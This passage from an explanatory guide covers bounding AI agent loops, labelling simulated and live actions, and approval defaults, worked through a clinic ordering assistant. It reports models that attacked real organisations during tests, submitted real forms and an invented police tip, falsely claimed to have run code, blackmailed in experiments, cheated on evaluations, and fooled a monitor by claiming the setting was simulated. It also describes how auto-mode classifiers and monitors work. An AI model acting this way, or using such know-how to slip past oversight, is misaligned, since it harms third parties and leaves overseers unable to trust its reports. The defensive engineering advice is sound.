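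Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 failures could run up charges for model use and tie up the model service. In 19, the stored history could outgrow what the model can read at once. The LangGraph and AutoGen frameworks account for 45 of the failures, but that may only reflect how many of the repositories use them.

To find failures that IAL-Scan had missed, the researchers checked the 264 projects with two other methods. Codex analysed each repository as a whole, and GPT-5.5 read files one at a time. These methods flagged 239 further locations, of which the researchers confirmed seven as failures. Most involved LangGraph cycles with limits IAL-Scan hadn't recognised, hand-written tool-call loops, code that coordinated agents partly outside a framework, or conversations between agents with no effective limit.

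We can't estimate what share of agents have the defect by dividing 47 by 6,549, which gives 0.7 per cent. The sample includes only public Python repositories tied to eight frameworks, and it gives hobby projects the same weight as widely used products. The search for missed failures covered only projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate, which left out the other 6,285. The model's review also varied between runs. Two further runs discarded four and eight of the 68 failures kept in the first, and every run may have discarded other real failures.

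The study could also overcount failures. The researchers confirmed them by reading code, but a hosting service may cut off every request after a minute, whatever the code permits. The study still establishes that real applications built with each of the eight frameworks contain the defect.

### A loop with an exit but no bound

One confirmed failure is in the open-source project Bisheng, in code that handles requests to models from the company Moonshot. It runs as follows:

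1. The code sends the conversation to the model.
2. The model's reply comes with a finish reason, a label that records why the model stopped writing. The label `tool_calls` means that it has requested a tool.
3. If the request is for a web search, the code adds the model's message and a tool message to the conversation.
4. While the label is `tool_calls`, the code goes back to step 1 with the longer conversation.

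The loop normally ends when the model returns a different label, but the code doesn't count rounds, tool calls or minutes. A prompt injection on a web page could keep the loop running by making the model search repeatedly, at the expense of whoever pays for the model.

The code's `break` command exits only the inner loop, which goes through the requested tools one by one, so it doesn't limit how many times the outer loop runs. If the model requests some other tool, the code exits the inner loop without adding anything for that request, finds that the label is still `tool_calls`, and calls the model again. Capping the outer loop at eight rounds would fix this, provided the program then reports that it stopped early.

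### What each limit misses

No single limit covers everything that can repeat.

| Limit on | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Endless model calls | Many tool calls within one turn |
| Tool calls | Endless searches, reads and writes | Model calls that request no tool, or one call that starts a large job |
| Retries | Endless attempts at one failed step | Retries at another level of the program |
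| Time | A run that drags on | A burst of actions before the deadline |
| Money | An unexpectedly large bill | Cheap actions with serious effects |
| Stored history | Ever longer inputs | A run that summarises its history and carries on |
| Side effects | Repeated drafts, messages or payments | Reading and model calls that cost money but change nothing |

The word "turn" is especially confusing because OpenAI's documentation uses it in two ways. *Runner* defines a turn as one model call, including any tool calls that result, while *Running agents* calls a whole run one "application-level turn". TanStack's *maxIterations*, which documents a similar limit for a web development library, includes a warning that one round can produce many parallel tool calls. If the assistant requested 30 drafts in a single reply, a limit of ten turns would not stop any of them.

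Conversely, a cap on tool calls doesn't stop a loop in which the model makes none. Hou and colleagues confirmed another failure in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the code adds a message telling it to respond with a real output and tries again. The conversation and the bill could keep growing while the tool-call count stayed at zero.

A retry limit on one loop doesn't limit the total number of retries if an outer loop can keep restarting it. In LiteRAG, another of the 47 projects, an inner loop calls the model until the program can read the resulting plan, and an outer loop starts over if the program rejects that plan. If only the inner loop had a limit, its retry count would reset to zero after each rejection.

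A time limit works only if something can enforce it in the middle of an action. If the agent's software checks the clock only before each model call, it will never reach the next check if a command hangs. The operating system can end that command and every program it started, so the local boundary can also enforce time limits.

Spending limits are best enforced outside the agent. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a gateway between agents and models that can cap the calls and spending of each session, with 25 calls and five dollars as its example. The gateway identifies each session by an ID the caller sends, so software that creates a new ID for each retry would also get a new allowance. The call counters expire after an hour by default, so a slow loop could outlast them.

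The amount of text a model can read at once does not always limit the length of a run, because some frameworks let the run continue after its history has grown too long. According to CrewAI's *Agents*, the framework summarises the history by default and continues the task, but developers can make the run stop with an error instead. Summarising saves money, but a poor summary might omit that the assistant has already saved the glove order, and the model could then save it again.

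The limit on side effects matters most for the clinic. The gateway can refuse to save more than ten drafts a day, regardless of the assistant's own counters. It should count drafts per day, not per run, because otherwise a restarted run could save ten more.

### Default limits in the major frameworks

Agent frameworks differ widely in their default limits. OpenAI's *Running agents* lists a default of ten turns for the JavaScript version of its framework. CrewAI allows 20 iterations and two retries after an error. Google's *Runtime Configuration* lists a default limit of 500 model calls per run for its Agent Development Kit.

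| Framework | Default | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, JavaScript | 10 turns | One turn can contain many tool calls |
| CrewAI | 20 iterations, 2 retries | It sets no time limit |
| Google Agent Development Kit | 500 model calls per run | Zero or a negative number removes the limit |
| Google's LoopAgent component | No maximum | The developer has to add one |
| LangGraph | Depends on the version | It counts steps, not model calls or tool calls |

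With Google's setting, a manager who enters 0 to stop the agent from calling the model would accidentally give it unlimited calls. If a developer turns on CrewAI's `reasoning` option, the agent plans before it acts, and unless the developer sets a maximum, it "will try until ready". CrewAI's *Customizing Agents* page gives the default number of iterations as 25, which differs from the figure on another page of its documentation.

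LangGraph's limit is the hardest to interpret. It counts steps of the program's graph, in which one model call is a step and one round of tool calls is another, however many tools run in parallel. This puzzled nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, whose agent had finished with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. Another user replied that the run had probably taken 33 to 35 steps, and derived the number of model calls, *N*, that fit under a limit *L*:

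*N* ≤ (*L* − *s*) / (*h* + 2)

Here *s* is the number of extra steps that run once, at the start or end, and *h* is the number that run around every model call. With no extra steps, a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls. Adding one step at the start and one before each call reduces this to 16. Adding a harmless logging step can therefore cause a working agent to fail. The reply recommends separate caps on model calls and tool calls, with the step limit set far above them as a last resort.

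The default has also changed. It was 25 when rkauf, in *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, asked for help with a limit of 100 that worked on a local machine but had no effect on the hosted service, which applied the stricter limit. LangChain, which makes LangGraph, later listed a change to the limit for one common type of agent in its notes for release 1.2.14. A service that applied a looser limit than the developer set would be more dangerous, so a developer should trigger the limit once in the environment where the agent will run.

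A new default may also leave older installations unchanged. Bubble, a no-code web app builder, sets a default limit of ten for workflows that trigger one another in apps created since 1 July 2024. According to Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection*, older apps have no limit unless someone enables it.

### How small limits add up

Small limits multiply when one process runs inside another. Suppose a program makes up to five attempts at a job, each attempt delegates four tasks to other agents, and each task can take up to ten turns. The delegated tasks can make 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 model calls without exceeding any limit. If the setting means five retries after the original attempt, there are six attempts and 240 calls. A single counter shared by all attempts and agents avoids this problem.

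The cost of a run also grows faster than its length, because the software sends the whole history to the model on every turn. Vendors charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Take a run that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per turn. The input for turn *k* is 5,000 + 2,000(*k* − 1), so the total input over *n* turns is:

5,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1)

Ten turns use 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 tokens. A hundred turns use 500,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.4 million, about 74 times as much. At an illustrative price of three dollars per million tokens, ten turns cost 42 cents and a hundred cost about 31 dollars. The formula leaves out the model's output, caching (which lowers the price of text the model has recently processed), and compaction (which replaces old history with a summary).

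A cap on model calls therefore doesn't determine the bill. Under the same assumptions, 200 calls use 2.8 million tokens when split into 20 separate ten-turn tasks, but 40.8 million in a single run.

The clinic could set its limits like this:

```toml
[limits.substitute_search]    # for each product
model_calls = 8

[limits.morning_run]          # all searches and retries together
model_calls = 40
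tool_calls  = 80
minutes     = 10
dollars     = 2.00

[limits.supplier_drafts]      # the gateway keeps this count
per_day     = 10
```

If 30 products were unavailable on the same morning, the limit of eight model calls per product would allow 240 calls, but the shared limit would stop the run at 40. The manager can find suitable limits by running the task 20 times on old stock lists and roughly doubling the length of the longest successful run.

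### What should happen at a limit

The run has to stop in a way that leaves someone able to tell what it did. The software should refuse new actions, let any request already on its way finish or time out, and save a record of what it has completed, what it hasn't begun and what it can't confirm. It should then tell a person:

> The assistant stopped after 40 model calls. It saved drafts for gloves and syringes. It found no substitute for the 10 cm dressings and did not check the last six items. No order has gone to the supplier.

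Not all frameworks produce a notice like this. OpenAI's raises an error at the turn limit, though the Python version lets the developer return a prepared message instead, such as "I couldn't finish within the turn limit." In CrewAI, the agent has to give its best answer when it reaches its limit. That may be fine for a summary of news articles, but an order based on a stock list could omit the syringes and still look complete.

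An error can also lose finished work. When LangGraph reaches its limit, the call fails without returning the partial result, which was nirgi's main worry. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* suggests tracking the remaining steps so that the program can return the partial result before they run out. A program can also save a checkpoint after every step and read it back after the error.

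A person should decide whether to restart an agent that has hit its limit. Many servers automatically restart a program that ends with an error, and if a server does this every time an agent hits its limit, the agent is in a new loop with no bound. Sample code can also restart an agent automatically. In the reply to nirgi, one example catches the error, reads the checkpoint and, in the same error handler, resumes the run with a limit of 200 instead of 50. A developer who copies it unchanged gets an agent that raises its own limit. The advice on LangChain's troubleshooting page is more careful, and is for developers who didn't expect many rounds to look for a cycle.

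Finally, repeating a request should do no harm. Suppose the gateway sends the glove order and the supplier saves it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the next run sends the order again, the clinic has drafts for 80 boxes. To prevent this, the gateway can attach an identifier to each order, and the supplier's system can return the existing draft if it receives the same identifier again. The gateway has to create the identifier once and store it with the order, because the supplier's system would treat a retry with a new identifier as a new order. If the supplier doesn't support identifiers, the gateway should treat the order as unconfirmed and leave it for the nurse to check on the website.

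After some of its own retries, OpenAI's framework removes recently saved items from the conversation history. This reduces duplicates there, but it can't remove a duplicate from a supplier's system.

### When a long run is worth it

Fixed limits also stop runs that would have succeeded. Nirgi's agent succeeded with 17 model calls, so a limit of ten would have stopped it. Stopping a run just before it finishes is especially wasteful, because the clinic pays for nearly all of it and may get nothing it can use.

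The comparison by Hou and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many failures an agent can miss under a tight time limit. They allowed Codex 180 seconds per project. It hit the time limit or an error limit in 75 of the 264 projects and found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures. More time would probably have helped, but they didn't test a longer limit, and Codex may have missed some of the other 18 failures in projects where it finished normally.

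The same comparison also supports fixed workflows. IAL-Scan follows set steps and uses a model only for the final review. It averaged 31 seconds and 4,200 tokens per project, while Codex averaged 116 seconds and 141,900 tokens. IAL-Scan's perfect score means little, because the 68 failures were the ones it had found itself. The difference in time and tokens is more informative, though it leaves out the researchers' work in writing rules for eight frameworks. That work is worthwhile for scanning thousands of repositories, but a long agent run may well be the better choice for a single investigation of an unfamiliar program.

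Neither result measures how much more an agent achieves if it runs for hours instead of minutes. OpenAI lists three outside services that keep a run going through long waits and restarts, so some developers evidently want long runs, but that demand doesn't show how much more they achieve. Long runs still need a limit, because for quite a while a stuck run can look the same from outside as one that is making progress.

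Renewable limits with checkpoints are a good compromise. For example, the agent gets 20 turns, saves its work and stops, and a program or a person decides whether it gets 20 more. A program can make this decision if it measures progress by something outside the model, such as the number of product codes verified against the catalogue. The model shouldn't make it, because the run would then be open-ended again. The number of renewals also needs a maximum, and several blocked actions in a row should bring in a person before the next checkpoint.

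Checkpoints can also reduce token use. If each block of 20 turns begins with a summary that fits within the original 5,000 tokens, five blocks use 2.4 million input tokens, compared with 10.4 million for a single 100-turn run. The saving depends on each summary including everything the next block needs.

A clinic could use a bounded workflow for its yearly stocktake, in which an AI assistant matches 600 typed item names to product codes in batches of 50. After each batch, a program counts how many of the assistant's codes exist in the catalogue and starts the next batch if at least 40 do. Twelve batches should be enough, but the manager allows 15, which leaves three for names that need a second try. A nurse matches any remaining names by hand.

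## Labelling simulated actions so that nobody takes them for real ones

The manager will want to try out a workflow like the stocktake before the clinic relies on it, and ordering needs a trial even more. Suppose the manager is thinking of letting the gateway submit orders that a nurse has approved, and asks the assistant to place a trial order for 40 boxes of gloves. The screen then shows "Order complete", the same message it would show if the trial had gone to the supplier's live system by mistake. The nurse may wait for gloves that will never come, or the clinic may have bought 40 boxes it didn't need.

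### Four things people call a simulation

People also use the word "simulation" for at least four different things.

| Kind | Where the answer comes from | What the clinic learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | The gateway builds the order and displays it without sending it | What the request would contain | Whether the supplier would accept it |
| Dry run against the real system | The supplier's system checks the order but doesn't save it | Whether the supplier would accept it at that moment | Whether it would still accept it later, and what would happen next |
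| Fake service | A program imitates the supplier's system | Whether the assistant copes with the replies that the program can give | Whether the supplier replies in the same way |
| Imitated reply | A language model writes what the supplier's system might return | How the assistant behaves in situations that nobody has programmed | Almost anything about the supplier |

The label on a simulated action should name the kind of simulation. A nurse who reads "simulated successfully" can reasonably expect the order to go through if the supplier's own system has just checked it, but not if a language model made up the supplier's reply.

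A dry run is also riskier than the other three, which can run with no connection to the supplier. It has to connect to the live system, usually with a live credential, and a single option in the request may be the only difference between the check and a real purchase.

Researchers began imitating tools' replies because building fake services is slow. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which replaces every tool with a language model. When the agent makes a tool call, this second model reads the tool's description, the inputs and the history, and writes a plausible result. An adversarial version also sets up situations in which the agent is likely to make a harmful mistake. Another model then rates how safely the agent behaved.

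Because none of the tools had to exist, the researchers could cover 36 toolkits and 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 per cent of the failures found this way would be valid failures in the real world. Even the safest agent failed 23.9 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose high-stakes tools and a model did the marking, so this figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary use.

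*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, returned to tools written as ordinary code, with mailboxes and bank accounts that change during the test so that a program can check the outcome. Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, still uses a model to imitate the tools' replies. The same model also plays the user while it probes another model. Anthropic concedes on its Alignment Science blog that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones.

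Testing on the live web avoids that problem, but the agent can then affect strangers. Such testing is common. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the public benchmarks for web search run on the live internet by default.

### Reports of work that nobody did

An agent can also imitate a tool's reply without being asked to. The model can easily write "Order placed, number 88213" whether or not it has called a tool. Transluce, a research laboratory, described such cases in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The OpenAI model claimed to have run code on a laptop it could not use, and when users questioned the claim, it often made up more details to defend it. Replit's agent was also wrong when it said that a rollback would not work. Asking an agent whether it really did something is therefore a poor check.

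When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published how often its models' replies misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reasoned. In coding tasks designed to tempt a model into this, the rate was 47.4 per cent for o3 and 16.5 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning. In conversations representative of ordinary use, it was 4.8 per cent for o3 and 2.1 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI was measuring its own models, both now old, and only some of these replies concerned an action that the model claimed to have taken.

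Even a 2 per cent rate of false reports would matter to a clinic. If the assistant reported on ten orders a week, about ten orders a year would go missing while the assistant reported them as placed.

Evidence from 2026 is less direct. METR's staff judged more than 100 solutions in their evaluations to be cheating, according to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. An agent that cheats hands in work that only looks finished, which is close to a false report of completion. But the catalogue includes only the cases that staff found most interesting in a quick review, so it can't show how often agents cheat.

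A simulation can lead to a false report even if the model invents nothing. The fake supplier replies "order accepted", that reply goes into the conversation history, and a later summary leaves out that the supplier was fake. The next morning's run then starts from a note that the clinic has ordered gloves.

### Test actions that reached real people

Mistaking a live action for a test can harm people outside the organisation. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, disclosed several cases. The main accounts, all published by Anthropic in 2026, are *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* and, for the forms, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

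| Test | What the operators expected | What the model had to go on | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security exercises, disclosed in July | A simulated network with no internet | A prompt that said the same | The model broke into systems of three organisations |
| AISI's security exercise, disclosed in August | A simulated target, with the internet deliberately on | No instruction to avoid the internet | Actions outside the exercise affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs |
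| Practice government form | A harmless copy of the form | A copy that had failed to load or that the model had closed | The model submitted the real form |
| Form with an instruction to stop | No final submission | An expectation that one more confirmation page would appear | The model submitted the form several times |
| Example tasks on random web pages | Sample tasks, with logins and personal information ruled out | No rule against submitting forms | The Philadelphia police received an invented homicide tip |

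Both the operators and the models were mistaken in the exercises disclosed in July. The test machines had internet access without Anthropic or Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knowing it, because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. It acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs live would have exposed the problem sooner. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

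In one exercise, the invented company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, so it found the real company and attacked it in four runs. Each time, it recognised that the system was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target had nothing to do with the exercise.

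Anthropic at first attributed most of this to a false belief that the prompt had given the models. In a follow-up on 9 September, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed, because it had based them on the models' written reasoning. Researchers had since restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

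The follow-up also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek, none of the model's recorded reasoning described the setting as a simulation, but 87 per cent treated the systems as part of the authorised exercise, and only 1 per cent raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party. A model can therefore treat a system as real and still act on the false assumption that it has permission to attack it.

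Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Many of those runs probably had no way to reach the internet, so the search doesn't show that the risk is four in 481 million. All of these findings are Anthropic's assessment of its own models, though it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

AISI's case is harder to interpret because the internet access was deliberate. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI's researchers as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

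The cases with forms involved no hacking. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* quotes the tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the police: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Search Engine Journal points out that the page described no suspect. Anthropic considers the impact of these cases minimal, and the police department's filter marked the tip as spam. But the tip arrived on 18 July and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, so if a detective had taken it seriously, nobody would have corrected it for more than two months.

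*AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on the opinion site PJ Media, reports that the State Department counted 20 visa applications from an Anthropic test model and processed none. Anthropic hasn't said which agency received the form the model was supposed to practise on, so it's unclear whether this is the same case.

In the practice-form case and in the attack on the company with the same name, the model couldn't reach the simulated target and went on to a real one. A test should end when its simulated target is unavailable. If the clinic's fake supplier crashes, the gateway should report the failure and never try the live supplier instead.

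### A label that the model cannot write

The prompt in the July exercises in effect labelled the setting as simulated, and it was wrong because nobody had derived it from the state of the network. A reliable label has to come from the software that executes the action, which handles both the request and the reply. In the clinic, that software is the gateway. The model can write anything in its own message, but it can't set or change the gateway's label.

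One field such as "status: success" isn't enough, because a trial can succeed too. The record needs three:

- `mode` is either live or simulated, with the kind of simulation.
- `effect` is what changed outside the clinic. It can be "none", "unknown" or a named change.
- `proof` is evidence of that change from the system where it took place.

Here is the glove order as a trial in the morning, a real attempt before lunch and a confirmed order 12 minutes later:

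| Field | Simulated | Attempted | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `id` | SIM-1043 | 1044 | 1044 |
| `time` | 09:10 | 11:30 | 11:42 |
| `order` | 40 boxes of gloves | 40 boxes of gloves | 40 boxes of gloves |
| `mode` | simulated, fake service | live | live |
| `sent_to` | orders.supplier-a.test | The supplier's live address | The supplier's live address |
| `effect` | none | unknown | order placed |
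| `proof` | none | none | Supplier's order 88213, read back at 11:42 |
| Text on screen | SIMULATED. The supplier has not received an order. | Sent but not confirmed. Do not order again yet. | Ordered. The supplier's number is 88213. |

The connection dropped at 11:30, before the supplier's reply arrived, so the gateway recorded the effect as "unknown". At 11:42, the gateway checked the supplier's system and found the order. A reply that only acknowledges the request would be weaker proof, since the supplier could still reject the order.

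Keeping `mode` and `effect` separate also helps catch a test that has started to affect real systems. In the July exercises, the operators would have entered "simulated" as the mode, while the network log showed connections to real companies. A program can treat that combination as an emergency. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar safeguard. When a classifier detects that a model in a test has unexpectedly gained internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

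The label has to appear wherever the result does. On screen, it should stay next to the order when the nurse scrolls. Every log line needs it, because people search logs and read single lines out of context. If the trial produces an email to a colleague, the gateway adds the label to the subject and the body. An exported spreadsheet needs a `mode` column, since a coloured banner disappears when someone saves the file as plain text. A SIM- prefix in the order number shows that the order is simulated even when someone copies only the number into a chat. Software that reads these files, such as the accounting system, should accept only rows marked "live".

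Some actions will still lack a label. Anyone about to carry out an unlabelled action should assume that it is live, but anyone who wants to rely on its result should assume that nothing happened.

### Separate credentials and addresses

Even a correctly labelled order can reach the wrong system, so the clinic also needs a test credential that the live supplier rejects and a test address that doesn't lead to that supplier. A mix-up then usually produces an error instead of a delivery. Stripe, a payment company, has long issued separate keys for testing and for real payments, and it labels the objects its system returns with a field called `livemode`.

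Simulations should also use domain names that cannot belong to a real company. Internet standards reserve names ending in `.test`, `.example` or `.invalid`, so nobody can register a real website under them. If the invented company in the July exercise had used one, its domain could not have clashed with a real company's. The model might still have searched for the company by name, so the test also has to run without internet access.

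Separating tests from live systems makes them less realistic. Anthropic has cut off the live internet in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It no longer runs some public tests and has moved others offline. An offline copy of the web can't be used to test how an agent handles a site that changed this morning. This hardly matters for a clinic, where the assistant has to deal with one supplier's order form and a fake version of that form is easy to keep up to date.

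### Why a successful dry run can mislead

If the supplier offers a dry run, the manager may prefer it to a fake service because the real system does the checking. But the real system can change between the check and the order. For example, the supplier may have 60 boxes at ten o'clock and 15 by two. A dry run may also skip steps, such as charging the account, that it can't perform without real effects.

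Two software operations tools show how much the details matter. Kubernetes runs programs across a cluster of computers, and its command-line tool offers two kinds of dry run. Terraform sets up servers and other cloud resources from a written description, and it can save its planned changes to a file.

| Check | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, `--dry-run=client` | Builds the request and prints it without submitting it | Rules that only the cluster applies |
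| Kubernetes, `--dry-run=server` | Sends the request through the cluster's permission checks and validation but doesn't store the result | Whatever follows storage, such as a program that fails to start |
| Terraform, saved plan | Compares the description with the existing resources and stores the resulting list of changes | Later changes made outside Terraform, and limits that the cloud provider enforces only during the real operation |

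In the terms used above, the client version in Kubernetes is a preview and only the server version is a dry run. The server version needs the same permission as the real change, so an agent allowed to test a deletion this way can also delete for real if it leaves out the dry-run option. Outside programs that take part in the cluster's checks must declare whether they have side effects. Kubernetes rejects a dry run that would trigger a program whose side effects can't be suppressed.

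Terraform's saved plans address a different problem, which is that the software may carry out changes other than the ones a person approved. If someone passes a saved plan to the `apply` command, Terraform carries it out without prompting for approval. The command fails if Terraform's record of the resources has changed since the plan was made. But changing a server by hand doesn't update that record, so Terraform may go ahead on outdated information.

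An agent can also bypass human approval by accident. If it shows a person the plan, gets their approval, and then runs `terraform apply -auto-approve` without the saved plan file, Terraform makes and carries out a new plan that nobody has seen.

### Tying an approval to one exact plan

The clinic's gateway can borrow the idea of the saved plan and add a check on the supplier's current data:

1. The gateway builds the plan from the supplier, the account, the action, the product code, the quantity, the price, the delivery date and an expiry time.
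2. It writes these in a fixed order and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the plan changes.
3. It builds the approval screen from the same data, not from the assistant's description. When the nurse approves, it stores the fingerprint with her name and the time.
4. Just before ordering, it fetches the current price and availability, rebuilds the plan and computes the fingerprint again.
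5. If the two match and the approval hasn't expired, it marks the approval as used and sends the order. Otherwise it refuses and shows the nurse the new plan.

If gloves cost 8 dollars a box when the nurse approves, the plan comes to 320 dollars. If the price rises to 9 dollars by the afternoon, the total becomes 360 dollars, the fingerprints differ, and nothing happens until she approves again. Repeated approvals could become tiresome with a supplier whose prices change hourly, so the plan could instead set a maximum total, say 340 dollars. The gateway would check the current total against that maximum, and small changes would no longer require a new approval.

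The price could still change in the short gap between steps 4 and 5. Only the supplier can close this gap, by accepting an order on the condition that the total is no more than 340 dollars. Similarly, Kubernetes gives each stored object a version number and rejects any update that includes an outdated one.

The fingerprint shows that the plan is the one the nurse approved, but not that she read it, and people approve many plans without reading them.

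### Whether to tell the model

Everyone at the clinic should know when an order is simulated. It is harder to decide whether to tell the assistant, because it may behave differently when told it is in a test.

In Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment experiments, which placed models in fictional companies, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else in the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, a model could look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested.

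In 2026, Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in about 30 per cent, but only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, their results don't establish what they would do on a real network.

The two findings are compatible, because a model may behave better if it treats a test as an inspection and take more risks if it treats the test as having no consequences. Either way, its behaviour in a labelled test does not reliably predict its behaviour in real work.

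A model may still realise that its actions are simulated even if nobody tells it. TechRadar quotes an Anthropic researcher who found that Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of its situation was "often unspoken". For their main case studies, the writers on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog chose transcripts in which the model didn't mention an evaluation, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out subtler awareness.

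People should therefore always see the label, but whether the model sees it should depend on the purpose of the run. If the nurse asks the assistant to show her how an order would work, the assistant should know that this is a demonstration, or it will tell her that the gloves are on their way. If the manager wants to find out whether the assistant respects its limits, the fake supplier's replies should look real to the assistant, and the gateway should add the label only to what people see. The manager can also run the same cases with and without the label in the model's input. If the results differ greatly, the labelled runs are a poor guide to how the assistant behaves in real use.

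In both tests and real work, the model can receive a true statement of what it may do, such as "You may contact this supplier and nobody else. If you can't reach it, stop and report." Because the wording is the same in both, it doesn't reveal the test or suggest that the model's actions don't matter. There is some evidence for this approach. When researchers added clues to the Opus 4.7 transcript that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. But a model can disobey an instruction, as Haiku 4.5 did when it was told to stop before submitting its form and submitted it anyway.

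A model's conclusion that it is in a test should never loosen a safeguard. Otherwise an attacker could loosen safeguards by writing "this is a training exercise" in a price list that the model reads. A second model that monitors the first can make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors missed the incident in the Mythos 5 transcript because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor should take the mode from the gateway's record and ignore the agent's claims about it.

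## Choosing who approves actions by default

The nurse's approval of an order is useful only if she looks at the order first. Her attention is limited, so the clinic has to decide which actions should wait for her approval and what should happen to the rest.

### Five approval defaults

| Default | Example | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Claude Code's Manual mode | The agent waits before most edits, commands and network requests | People stop reading the prompts |
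| A person approves a plan | Claude Code's plan mode | The agent changes nothing until someone accepts its proposal | Later actions may depart from the plan |
| Actions inside a sandbox run freely | Codex's default | The agent asks only when it needs to cross the boundary | It can damage anything inside |
| A second model reviews actions | Claude Code's auto mode | The second model allows or blocks each action it receives | It misses some dangerous actions and blocks some harmless ones |
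| Nobody reviews anything | `bypassPermissions` in Claude Code, `--yolo` in Codex | Almost every action runs at once | Mistakes and attacks take effect immediately |

Products often combine these. When a user accepts a plan in Claude Code, they can choose to continue in auto mode, where the second model reviews the individual steps. According to Anthropic, the keyboard shortcut that normally leaves plan mode approves the plan if the approval prompt is open, so a user could approve a plan by accident.

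Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode refuses whatever would otherwise need approval, which suits runs with nobody present to answer.

### From asking by default to model review

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described Claude Code's existing default as safe but acknowledged that its frequent prompts prevented users from starting a large task and leaving it running. Auto mode began as an optional preview on 24 March 2026 and became available to all users on 10 July. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had chosen another default could keep it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch.

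On 23 September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through a cloud provider, so they had to opt in to auto mode. Version 2.1.283 extended the auto mode default to interactive sessions on every plan and cloud provider, apart from the HIPAA exception. It must have been released by 6 October, because Anthropic fixed a fault in the later version 2.1.290 on that date. Scripted runs that don't specify a mode start in Manual.

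Anthropic updated its August announcement on 22 October to say that auto mode would become the default in most of the Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before it became the default for their organisations. A company on an Enterprise plan could therefore have programmers working in auto mode while its office staff still approved actions in the apps, so an administrator has to check the two products separately.

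In March, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By September, its documentation did not list isolation as a requirement and described a sandbox as an additional defence. Claude Code's own sandbox is off by default, so the second model is probably the main barrier in many sessions.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls the second model a classifier. In auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

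1. Claude Code applies the rules that the user and the administrator have written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule produces a prompt, and a narrow allow rule usually lets the action run. Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit almost any code.
2. It allows most read-only actions and most file edits inside the working folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands.
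4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can try something safer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4 per cent. If errors at that rate were independent, a run of 100 harmless calls would have about a one in three chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33), which is a good reason to let the agent continue after a block.

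The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but Claude Code removes Claude's explanations and the tools' results. Claude therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hidden text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. This avoids the mistake of the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning about being in a simulation. But the classifier also lacks some useful information. If Claude tries to cancel a job, for example, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up.

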